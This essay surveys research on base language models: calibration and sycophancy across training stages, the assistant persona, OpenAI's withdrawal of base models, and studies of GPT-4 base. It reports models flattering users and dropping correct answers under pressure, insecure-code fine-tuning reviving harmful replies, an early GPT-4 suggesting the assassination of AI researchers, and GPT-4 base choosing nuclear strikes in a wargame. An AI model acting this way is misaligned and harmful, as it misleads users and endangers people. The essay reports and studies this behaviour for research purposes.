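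This study needed only samples, but they had to come from matched checkpoints at every stage of training. Its researchers work at the University of Sheffield and had no special access.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

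ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 600 questions and gets 87% of them right, and is 55% confident on another 400 and gets 49% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.072.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D with how often those options were correct, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after tuning. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams, so tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable while leaving its exam knowledge largely intact.

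The two training objectives suggest why. Suppose an answer is right with frequency q and the model gives it probability p. The average prediction loss,

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

is lowest when p equals q, so training to predict pushes the model towards accurate probabilities. If training instead gives one point for choosing the right one of two answers, the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With q at 0.7, this is highest when p is 1. A model trained to that optimum would always be certain and would be wrong 30% of the time.

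*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. It compares three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer. The base model and the instruction-tuned version, which both learned by predicting text, were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. One model family isn't enough to confirm the explanation, and the chat format may also contribute to miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

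OpenAI's test required log probabilities from GPT-4 before and after tuning. Outsiders could not repeat it when the report appeared because OpenAI had not released the base model, though it later let a few researchers use it. Outsiders can run the same kind of test on open models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses downloadable pairs of untuned and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

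### Where sycophancy begins

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, which includes RLHF, because raters often like answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by examining the earlier training stages of three models with public checkpoints.

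The researchers used three tests of sycophancy. In the first, a user disputes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the second, a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. In the third, the model gives advice on personal problems, which is scored for signs such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

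| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
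| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Instruction tuning raised the scores for personal advice by 27 to 35 points, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the problem in their data from the start of training.

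The base models' scores are harder to interpret. On the opinion test, a model choosing randomly between the two positions would agree with the user half the time, so a score of 71% is less extreme than it looks. All three base models also abandoned correct answers more often than their tuned versions did, which could mean that they were deferring to the user or that their answers were unstable.

Huang and Cai (2026) separated the two in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They describe a moral scenario, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and write the model's first verdict themselves. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark. They measure how much more likely the model is to switch its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B switched with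 an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark.

Huang and Cai ran this test on 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In most lines, the models were already giving way to users before tuning began. But in OLMo 3 7B, the measure jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, as the developers added instruction data to the later part of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during instruction tuning. A modern base model may therefore already have been trained on the kind of data whose effect a researcher wants to measure, which makes it a weaker control than GPT-3 was.

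Base models also poorly predicted which questions a tuned model would give way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tested this on six released models, after accounting for how the models answered without pressure. The base checkpoint removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while the released model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. An auditor would learn more from an assistant's intermediate checkpoints than from its base model.

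Preference training can still increase sycophancy substantially. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. This rate must be a different measure from the opinion score in the table, which was already about 80% before DPO and so could not have doubled. The researchers also retrained the model on parts of the preference data, and one part alone produced more sycophancy than the full set. They found that a model picks up sycophancy when the model that wrote the preferred answers is more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. Retraining gives stronger evidence of cause than comparing checkpoints, and the two results together suggest that the contents of the preference data matter more than whether preference training is used.

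Yang and colleagues' behavioural tests needed only text responses, while Huang and Cai's main measure needed log probabilities. Both teams worked at universities and used public checkpoints. Neither could have traced the behaviour through training if they had only had the final models.

### Where the assistant persona comes from

The same approach can test janus's idea that a base model contains many characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had tuned models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers passing between layers of the network. They averaged the activations for each role to get a vector. They then subtracted the average of these role vectors from the model's activation in its normal assistant persona, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

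Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction existed before tuning by taking it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the activations of the matching base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to", 400 times at each strength. As the strength increased, the completions more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. They conclude that the assistant persona derives mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

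The experiment shows that the direction already had a related meaning in the base models, but it doesn't show that those models would have adopted this persona unprompted. The researchers needed the parameters of both the base and tuned versions, because an ordinary API doesn't let users alter activations. The team included people from Anthropic but used Google and Meta models that anyone can download. Outsiders could repeat the experiment on those models, but not on Claude or ChatGPT, whose base versions are not public.

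Training an assistant on harmful examples may bring back traces of its base model. Earlier work had found that training an assistant on insecure code can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that a base model, its aligned version and a version trained on insecure code give to the tokens of harmful replies. The base and insecure-code versions gave them similarly high probabilities, and the aligned version gave them much lower ones. This suggests that training on insecure code weakened the earlier alignment tuning, although two models can give the same text similar probabilities for different reasons. The comparison required log probabilities from all three versions.

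Other traits hardly survive tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the pretraining text described AI, then tested the resulting models for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Tuning removed most of the differences the pretraining text had produced. An outsider would need enough computing power to train models for this experiment, because downloading an existing pair of base and tuned models doesn't let them change the pretraining text.

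## Which base models were withdrawn, and what could no longer be done?

By June 2024, customers could no longer repeat janus's comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002, as any OpenAI customer could in November 2022. OpenAI had retired both models, and then so had Microsoft, which sold them through its Azure cloud service. Most of the dates are in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its running list of retired models.

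| Date | Change | Base models OpenAI still offered to the public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI introduces its Completions API, which continues any text, with GPT-3 | ada, babbage, curie, davinci |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI closes code-davinci-002 after three days' notice | ada, babbage, curie, davinci |
| 22 August 2023 | OpenAI releases babbage-002 and davinci-002 | the four GPT-3 models, babbage-002, davinci-002 |
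| 4 January 2024 | OpenAI shuts down the four GPT-3 models | babbage-002, davinci-002 |
| 28 October 2024 | OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on both | babbage-002, davinci-002 |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shuts down both | none |

OpenAI announced the last shutdown a year in advance and appears to have kept to the date. *OpenAI API models*, a page on the independent tracker endoflife.date, listed both models as ended on 28 September 2026, and in November OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create completion*, still named davinci-002 that month, but the page was probably out of date, since it also named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had the same shutdown date.

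Microsoft kept code-davinci-002 and the GPT-3 base models available on Azure until 14 June 2024, five months longer than OpenAI, but retired babbage-002 and davinci-002 there in January 2025, 20 months before OpenAI.

### Why code-davinci-002 has two shutdown dates

OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 twice, under 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, without explaining why. The likely reason is that public access ended in March, while some researchers kept theirs for longer.

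On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Codex, its family of code-writing models, that Thursday. jkronand (2023) wrote on Twitter that they were about to publish a tutorial on prompting methods for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tutorial used the Codex model code-davinci-002, and jkronand said that the past year's papers in the field had used it too. Someone replied that academics should not have relied on a closed model.

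The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, who said Codex had always been a free, limited beta with heavy rate limits. That is a reasonable answer to a business that built a product on Codex, but the beta included the strongest base model OpenAI offered, and nobody could download a copy before the deadline. After criticism, chief executive Sam Altman wrote "We didn't realize how much people liked this model" and promised to keep supporting it for researchers, who had to apply for access.

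The model kept running after the public closure. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June, ten weeks after the closure. The January 2024 date is therefore probably when OpenAI planned to retire the model for the remaining users too.

### What replaced the retired models

OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model. Its list now recommends gpt-4o under the March entry and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct under the January one, both also tuned models. Users who just wanted working code may have lost little, and The Decoder thought GPT-3.5 was probably better at programming. But anyone who wanted a base model had to go back to davinci, the original GPT-3.

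OpenAI withdrew davinci next. Its replacement, davinci-002, cost $2 per million tokens instead of $20. Microsoft's *davinci-002* page describes a smaller, faster model that people used mainly for fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *davinci-002* page rates its intelligence as low and advises most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One developer wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?* that the retired GPT-3 models were much better and that the new ones became useful only after extensive fine-tuning. This is only an impression, but the lower price and Microsoft's description also suggest a weaker model. OpenAI's best public base model therefore probably got worse twice in ten months, while its chat models improved.

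### OpenAI's stated reasons

On 6 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire the GPT-3 models and had no plans to release new public models on the Completions API. It would focus on the chat API, which it had introduced in March and which already accounted for 97% of API use of its GPT models. OpenAI had found that more structured prompts often gave better results, and that chat could handle the vast majority of what customers had done with completions. It also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity.

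The company's security reason was that chat requests lower the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text that a model is processing and the model follows them. Chat requests do this by keeping the developer's instructions apart from the user's text. A researcher who only wants a model to continue a document has given no instructions for an attacker to override.

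These are reasons for building chat products. OpenAI did not argue that base models were dangerous or that nobody needed them. The 97% figure measures the volume of use, so a few dozen researchers working in Loom would hardly affect it. The public had already lost access to code-davinci-002 when OpenAI published the figure.

OpenAI's main rivals did not offer base versions of their strongest models as replacements. Anthropic has not made the base versions of Claude public, and Google sells Gemini as a finished product. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) treats both Claude and Gemini as closed commercial systems. Google does let people download the base versions of its smaller Gemma models, and Lu and colleagues used one of these in their work on the assistant persona.

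### What the Completions API could do

The API had several functions that mattered more to researchers than to most customers.

| Function | Limit | Use in research |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of generated tokens | the 5 most likely tokens at each step, plus the one sampled | measuring calibration and mode collapse |
| Returning the prompt with its log probabilities | the model's context length | scoring a text the model did not write |
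| Several continuations of one prompt | 128 per request | branching in Loom |
| Ranking continuations by probability | 20 candidates | keeping the text the model finds most likely |

To score a finished text, a researcher submitted it as the prompt, asked for no new tokens and requested the prompt back with its log probabilities. This let outsiders obtain log P(y | x) for any text. When OpenAI announced the retirements, its chat API returned no log probabilities, though the company said it was working to add them. It later did so for tokens its tuned chat models generate, but not for text the user supplies. By late 2023 OpenAI scored supplied text only with its base models, so the September 2026 shutdown also ended that service.

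The ranking function generated up to 20 continuations on OpenAI's servers and returned the one with the highest log probability per token. Loom users had little need for it because they wanted to choose continuations themselves, and the most probable text is often repetitive. Anyone with log probabilities can also do the ranking on their own computer, but a good base model to generate the candidates was harder to replace.

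Researchers could also send the Completions API an empty prompt. The model then began a new document, so they could see what it produced with no context.

#### Custom fine-tunes

Customers could fine-tune OpenAI's base models on their own data. Researchers could therefore add one trait to a model that had not been trained as an assistant, and then study the effect. The fine-tuned model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so customers never received its parameters.

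On 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down every model that customers had made with its original fine-tuning service. Customers could retrain on babbage-002, davinci-002 or a newer chat model, and OpenAI acknowledged that the move would be hard for them. A researcher who retrained on the same data still got a different model, because the starting parameters had changed.

New fine-tuning on babbage-002 and davinci-002 ended ten months later. OpenAI recommended gpt-4o-mini instead, so an experiment would have to start from a model already trained as an assistant. Existing fine-tunes of the two base models kept working, and OpenAI set their shutdown for 23 October 2026. OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning altogether, and the last eligible customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

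### The cost to replication

To estimate how much research depended on Codex, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan searched arXiv, an online repository of papers, for computer science papers written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They found 96. In their AI Snake Oil article *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, they call this a likely undercount because it leaves out unfinished papers and work published elsewhere.

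The search could also have counted too many papers, because a paper can mention Codex in its abstract without running it, and the name covered four retired models, including code-davinci-002. The post first refers to "about a hundred" papers that used Codex, then to "hundreds" that nobody would be able to reproduce, but the count supports only the smaller figure. The count also isn't specific to alignment research, and a search of arXiv would miss the blog posts where much of the work with Loom appeared.

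Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on the exact number. If a researcher repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, the original paper may have been wrong, or the two models may differ. The researcher needs the original model to find out which. Kapoor and Narayanan also worried about newer models, because at the time OpenAI promised to keep fixed versions for only three months. OpenAI ended up keeping the March 2023 version of GPT-4 until March 2026.

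OpenAI also planned to redirect requests for ada, babbage, curie and davinci to the replacement models automatically. A researcher who ran an old script in 2024 could therefore have received results from davinci-002 under the name "davinci", with no error message.

Michaelov and colleagues sort the difficulties of research on closed models into three problems:

- Versioning: a developer can change or retire a model. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can now investigate why.
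- Credit assignment: a commercial system may add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so its behaviour can't be attributed to the language model alone.
- Restricted information: most closed systems return only text. Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't solve this, because the number it writes down need not match the probability it assigns to its answer.

By this standard, the original GPT-3 was unusually good for a closed model. It returned log probabilities, and Michaelov and colleagues cite it as an example of a company hosting a language model without adding other components around it. Its weakness was versioning, and they conclude that research on GPT-3 expired when the model was withdrawn.

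How much the loss of access matters depends on what the research was for. Michaelov and colleagues accept using closed models to show that something is possible and to generate candidate solutions that people can check. Using Loom to look for research ideas is the second kind of use. A good argument that a model produced in 2022 is still good, and people can check it without the model, but Loom users can no longer generate more with that model.

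The withdrawals did more harm to comparisons between models. The dispute over mode collapse involved davinci, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and OpenAI had retired all four by 4 January 2024. The replication of janus's lawyer story was inconclusive because it used too low a temperature, and repeating it at temperature 1 would have taken minutes before the models were retired. Researchers can still use models with downloadable parameters to test the general claim about tuning, but they can no longer check the original result.

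### The loss record that OpenAI published in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released some information about its base models, but not the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. He describes most modern AI methods as ways of using the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of text, and says OpenAI published its own figures even though they would help competitors judge its progress.

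OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity. This is the average log probability per token with its sign reversed (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so lower is better. The earlier sentence about wet streets, which scored −6.73 over four tokens, has a log-perplexity of 1.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In a year, the probability of a typical 100-token passage of code would become about 9 times higher at the earlier rate (e^2.2) and about 6 million times higher at the later rate (e^15.6).

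The base models that outsiders can't use are quickly getting better at prediction. Of the models in the record, GPT-3.5 is the only one whose base version OpenAI had offered to the public, as code-davinci-002.

Outsiders also have trouble interpreting the figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models give the same text a total log probability of −900, but one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. The models have predicted the text equally well, yet their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. That difference exceeds four years of progress at the earlier rate. If the newer tokenizer used fewer tokens, the change could have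 hidden some real improvement after GPT-4.

According to the same post, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz thinks this suggests that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

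With access to the base models, outsiders could test these explanations by scoring other texts and dividing by bytes instead of tokens. A week later, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov was able to vary the text in this way using models with downloadable parameters. He found that when the perplexity of their base models stays the same, finished reasoning models improve about 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of training data. He was unsure whether it would hold for closed models such as OpenAI's, whose base versions outsiders cannot score.

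## Who got base-model access through researcher programs, and what did they report?

From late March 2023, anyone who wanted to keep using code-davinci-002 through OpenAI had to apply to its Researcher Access Program. A reply in jkronand's Twitter thread about the closure announced this and linked to the form.

An earlier version of that form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, invited research on deploying AI responsibly and reducing its risks. Applicants gave their research area, question, method, and estimated timeline and budget, and could list past work. They could also name which "models available for researchers" they wanted, so OpenAI's program apparently offered some models that ordinary customers couldn't use.

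OpenAI replied only to the people it selected, so rejected applicants could not tell whether they had been refused or were still waiting. Kapoor and Narayanan objected on AI Snake Oil that nobody outside the company knew who counted as a researcher, how long the wait would be or how many people would get in. Successful applicants could use Codex only "for a limited period of time", and OpenAI did not say how long, which made the access a poor basis for a study that might take a year.

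Some research with code-davinci-002 appeared after the closure. *GPT-Fathom*, published in September 2023, compared OpenAI's models and used code-davinci-002 as the base model of the GPT-3.5 series. The team could have run it through the program, through Microsoft's Azure service or before the closure. Code-davinci-002 did far better than the GPT-3 models in every category of test. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with RLHF, scored about the same as code-davinci-002 or slightly worse on most benchmarks other than coding.

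People without an approved account could sometimes send requests through someone else's. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* offered AI safety researchers and creative writers this kind of access to code-davinci-002. The post must date from August 2023 or later, because it lists davinci-002 among the public alternatives. It also recommended Loomsidian, a version of Loom by the developer parafactual. Because of such sharing, the number of approved accounts, even if OpenAI published it, would understate the number of users.

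### How many people got GPT-4 base?

In March 2023, Altman also offered researchers the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in tuned form that month. Gwern later tried to find out who had received it, and wrote in 2024 that very few people seemed to have access despite Altman's public promise. As far as he could establish, janus and maybe two others had it, and more people used the model through them.

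Gwern's estimate is informal, though he has good contacts among the people most likely to want the model. At least one published paper suggests that the estimate was too low, or that access spread further than he knew. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested GPT-4 base months before he made the estimate. The six researchers, from Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern University, wrote that they chose their models by popularity and by "our access to them". They may have been among the others Gwern mentioned without naming, or have used somebody else's account. Microsoft researchers also used the model in 2023, but Microsoft had little need for a researcher program because it was OpenAI's main commercial partner.

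Some early accounts of an unrestrained GPT-4 describe a model other than the base model. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had about 50 outside testers try to make it misbehave. One of them, Nathan Labenz, spent two months on it and found the early version totally amoral. When he played an opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Labenz described that version as heavily trained with RLHF to be "purely helpful". It complied with terrible requests because OpenAI had trained it to comply and had not yet trained it to refuse, whereas a base model has had neither kind of training.

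A few people saw base-model outputs through friends. The humorist Simon Rich, who worked on *I Am Code*, a book of poems by code-davinci-002, received satirical headlines that an OpenAI researcher had generated with GPT-4 base. One was "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be." Rich thought some of them were good enough for *The Onion*. The same researcher had earlier stopped helping with the poems. The writers said he stopped because he feared for his reputation once they began calling the model an author.

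### Janus's account of GPT-4 base

In late 2023, janus gave the fullest description of GPT-4 base by an outside user, replying to someone who had heard of people using the model but had never seen them discuss it. Janus assembled the reply mostly from chat messages and called it a scattering of impressions. OpenAI had not yet given janus permission to share outputs, so janus removed a passage quoted as an example. Readers therefore had to rely on janus's judgement of the model, whereas they had been able to find the invented quotations in *Language Ex Machina* for themselves.

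Janus judged GPT-4 base far more intelligent than code-davinci-002, and felt that the improvement was much bigger than the one from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. In Loom, janus generated four continuations of 100 tokens at a time. Often all four were technically correct and insightful, and almost always at least one was worth continuing. Janus still cut many of them partway through, where the text fell short of its best. More than half of the rejected branches and cut-off pieces were good enough to bookmark for later.

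Janus therefore spent fewer choices on rejecting nonsense than with earlier base models, and more on setting a direction.

In one session, janus gave the model a description of GPT models and had it write in janus's own voice. It produced the core ideas of "Simulators", including the idea that a model with no goals of its own can simulate characters with any goals. Earlier base models had also done this, but with much more steering and mostly through metaphor. The model probably hadn't memorised the essay, which dates from September 2022, because it usually guessed that it was writing in 2020 or 2021. Janus's selection of branches is a more serious worry, because someone who already holds a theory will recognise it in a branch and keep that branch, even if they add no words. However, janus said that the model inferred almost all the ideas janus was watching for, including many in branches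 that janus left out because of their tone.

Janus considered the model definitely useful for alignment research at the stage where people are still working out the basic concepts, and thought that having it in 2020 would have put janus much further ahead. In the same session, janus also lost some control over the text. The model's output distracted janus from the planned path, mostly with poetic passages that were too good to drop, so the finished text wandered more than janus had intended.

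#### Inferring the author

Janus and others use "truesight" to mean a model's ability to infer who wrote a text, or other facts about its origin, from the text alone. From a couple of carefully written paragraphs, GPT-4 base tended to infer a good deal about janus. With less evidence, it made the mistakes a stranger might make, and inferred that janus was more typical of people in the field, more fanatical or more conventionally educated.

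Jozdien, who co-wrote *The Compleat Cybornaut*, reported that Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had tried GPT-4 base as a writing assistant. Drexler simulated a conversation to get help with a draft, and the simulated character kept insisting that Drexler had written it. In another anecdote, a programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her own repository of drafts with her name in it.

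When Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, asked about records of such incidents, janus described a test that anyone with access could repeat. Janus added the words "comment by" after a comment from the discussion and read off the probabilities of the next token. The tokens that begin Gwern's name had a total probability of about 92% after one of his comments, while Barnes's name had about 6% after one of hers.

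The second figure looks weak until one asks how likely her name was to begin with. Janus measured the evidence in the text as

log p(Beth | Barnes's comment) − log p(Beth | Gwern's comment) = 7.00

With natural logarithms, this makes her name e^7.00, or about 1,100, times more likely after her own comment than after Gwern's. The subtraction controls for how likely her name would be after any comment on that post. Janus repeated the test on davinci-002, a weaker base model then on public sale, which janus said had the same training cutoff as GPT-4. The token for Gwern's name was 66 times less likely than in the first test, and the token for Barnes's name was 576 times less likely. Her token's probability was about 0.01%.

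Gwern was easy to identify because he had posted more than 11,000 comments on the forum and few people write about language models as he does. Another user soon got the public, tuned version of GPT-4 to name him in all ten tries. For Barnes's comment, though, ChatGPT suggested much more famous people, such as Sam Altman and Yann LeCun. Tuning evidently leaves much of the ability to identify authors in place, but it may narrow the guesses towards famous people.

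Janus's demonstration with GPT-4 base helped inspire a MATS project on what language models can infer about an essay's author. One of the project's researchers easily repeated the identification of Gwern on a publicly available model. Outsiders could therefore do this work without GPT-4 base, although they could not have run the log-probability test on GPT-4 themselves.

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities usually give a tuned model a set task, but truesight turned up when people let a base model continue open-ended text. Jozdien therefore wanted more testing of base models, but mainly more open exploration of any model, because an evaluator has to know that an ability might exist before designing a test for it.

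#### Flawed prompts and stubborn readings

GPT-4 base was also harder to use. When a prompt contained an inconsistency, earlier base models continued with a more surreal story. GPT-4 base often failed to continue normally if the prompt had a flaw that the story didn't explain. Several times it generated gibberish, then a complaint about the gibberish, then the token that ends a document. Its continuations of dull prompts were also dull. Janus could use Loom to improve a good prompt, but found it hard to rescue one that started below a certain standard.

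More important for cyborgism, janus sometimes could not steer GPT-4 base to an outcome just by selecting among its outputs, even when the text so far made that outcome seem possible. With other base models, janus could basically always do this. When janus added something that GPT-4 base had treated as improbable, the model's continuations tended not to build on it.

Gwern's explanation was that a better predictor draws stronger conclusions from the same prompt. Bayes' rule shows why this makes steering harder. Suppose a user wants satire, but the model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the document is a sober technical essay. The user keeps a sentence that is ten times as likely in satire as in such an essay. The odds fall to 100 to 1, so the next branches will still be sober. If a weaker model had started at 10 to 1, the same sentence would have brought it to even odds.

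Helpful sentences are also rarer. If a quarter of continuations go the way the user wants, a set of four will contain at least one 68% of the time, compared with 2% if only one in 200 does. (These numbers are illustrative.) A Loom user can still type the sentence, but then has to know what to write.

Janus compared this stubbornness to working with a mode-collapsed model, except that it depended on the context and didn't pull every text towards one style. GPT-4 base could also show ordinary mode collapse when the prompt contained text by a tuned model. A researcher who puts assistant-written text into the prompt could therefore find mode collapse in a base model and wrongly conclude that pretraining had caused it.

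These impressions complicate the case for steering base models. Most of the continuations were better, but a person who only selected among them had less control over where the text could go. The evidence is thin, since Janus had used the model deeply in an open-ended way only twice and thought its best performance had yet to be found.

### Papers that tested GPT-4 base

The published tests used GPT-4 base mainly as a control, in the way that other researchers use the base versions of open models.

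In one of the first reports, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Microsoft researchers gave the base and released versions of GPT-4 the same medical questions and found that the base version generally scored 3% to 5% higher. On the six parts of two sets of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, the base model led by an average of 4.1 points when the prompt had no worked examples and 1.5 points when it had five. One might expect the opposite, since tuning is supposed to help most when the prompt has no examples.

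OpenAI's slightly earlier *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the base and tuned models on a broader set of exams. Their average scores were nearly equal (73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after tuning), but scores on individual exams differed widely, with some favoring the base model and others the tuned one.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
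| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

The chemistry exam has only 60 questions and the gap there is seven answers, so some of these differences could be chance. The medical result is based on more questions, and the difference is in the same direction on nearly every test. Tuning probably made GPT-4 slightly less accurate in medicine but not less capable overall. Users of the released model could not have discovered this loss because they had no base model to compare it with.

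Rivera and colleagues used the base model to study behaviour in a wargame. Eight copies of a model each governed an invented nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model from each of three starting points. The table gives the results for the neutral start, in which no nation had yet attacked another. The escalation score is the average number of points per nation per turn, with −2 for each peacemaking action and up to 60 for each nuclear one.

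| Model | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |

GPT-4 base took nuclear action at similar rates from the other two starting points, 7.1% and 6.7%. One of its justifications for a strike ended "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher escalation score because it took about twice as many actions, most of them milder.

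The 7% could reflect random selection more than a tendency toward aggression. If the model had picked from the list at random, it would have chosen each action 3.7% of the time and the two nuclear options a combined 7.4%. GPT-4 base also had a shorter context window, so Rivera and colleagues left the record of past actions out of its prompts. They tested the effect of such changes and found no significant difference.

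In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making", the researchers expected GPT-4 base to behave less carefully than the tuned models. They reported its results separately and warned that it did not represent products in use. They included it because people can undo safety tuning fairly easily. GPT-4 chose no nuclear actions from any starting point, while GPT-4 base, which had much the same knowledge, launched about 20 nuclear strikes a game. The comparison also shows that GPT-4's restraint came from its tuning rather than from its intelligence or knowledge of history.

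A researcher also tested GPT-4 base for signs that its training data included BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. BIG-Bench files contain a unique string of characters so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen text that developers were supposed to exclude. The blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes the researcher, who found that GPT-4 base could reproduce the string and perfectly recalled large portions of code for four of the 19 BIG-Bench tasks tested. One of the four was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

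The string alone is weak evidence that a model trained on the test data, because it also appears on web pages that discuss it. The recalled code is stronger evidence. The blogger concluded that models do well on benchmarks because they trained on the test data, but four tasks are too few to support that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tuned model, could also reproduce the string, so this kind of check doesn't strictly require a base model. A base model suits it better, though, because the researcher can supply the start of a file and see whether the model produces the rest.

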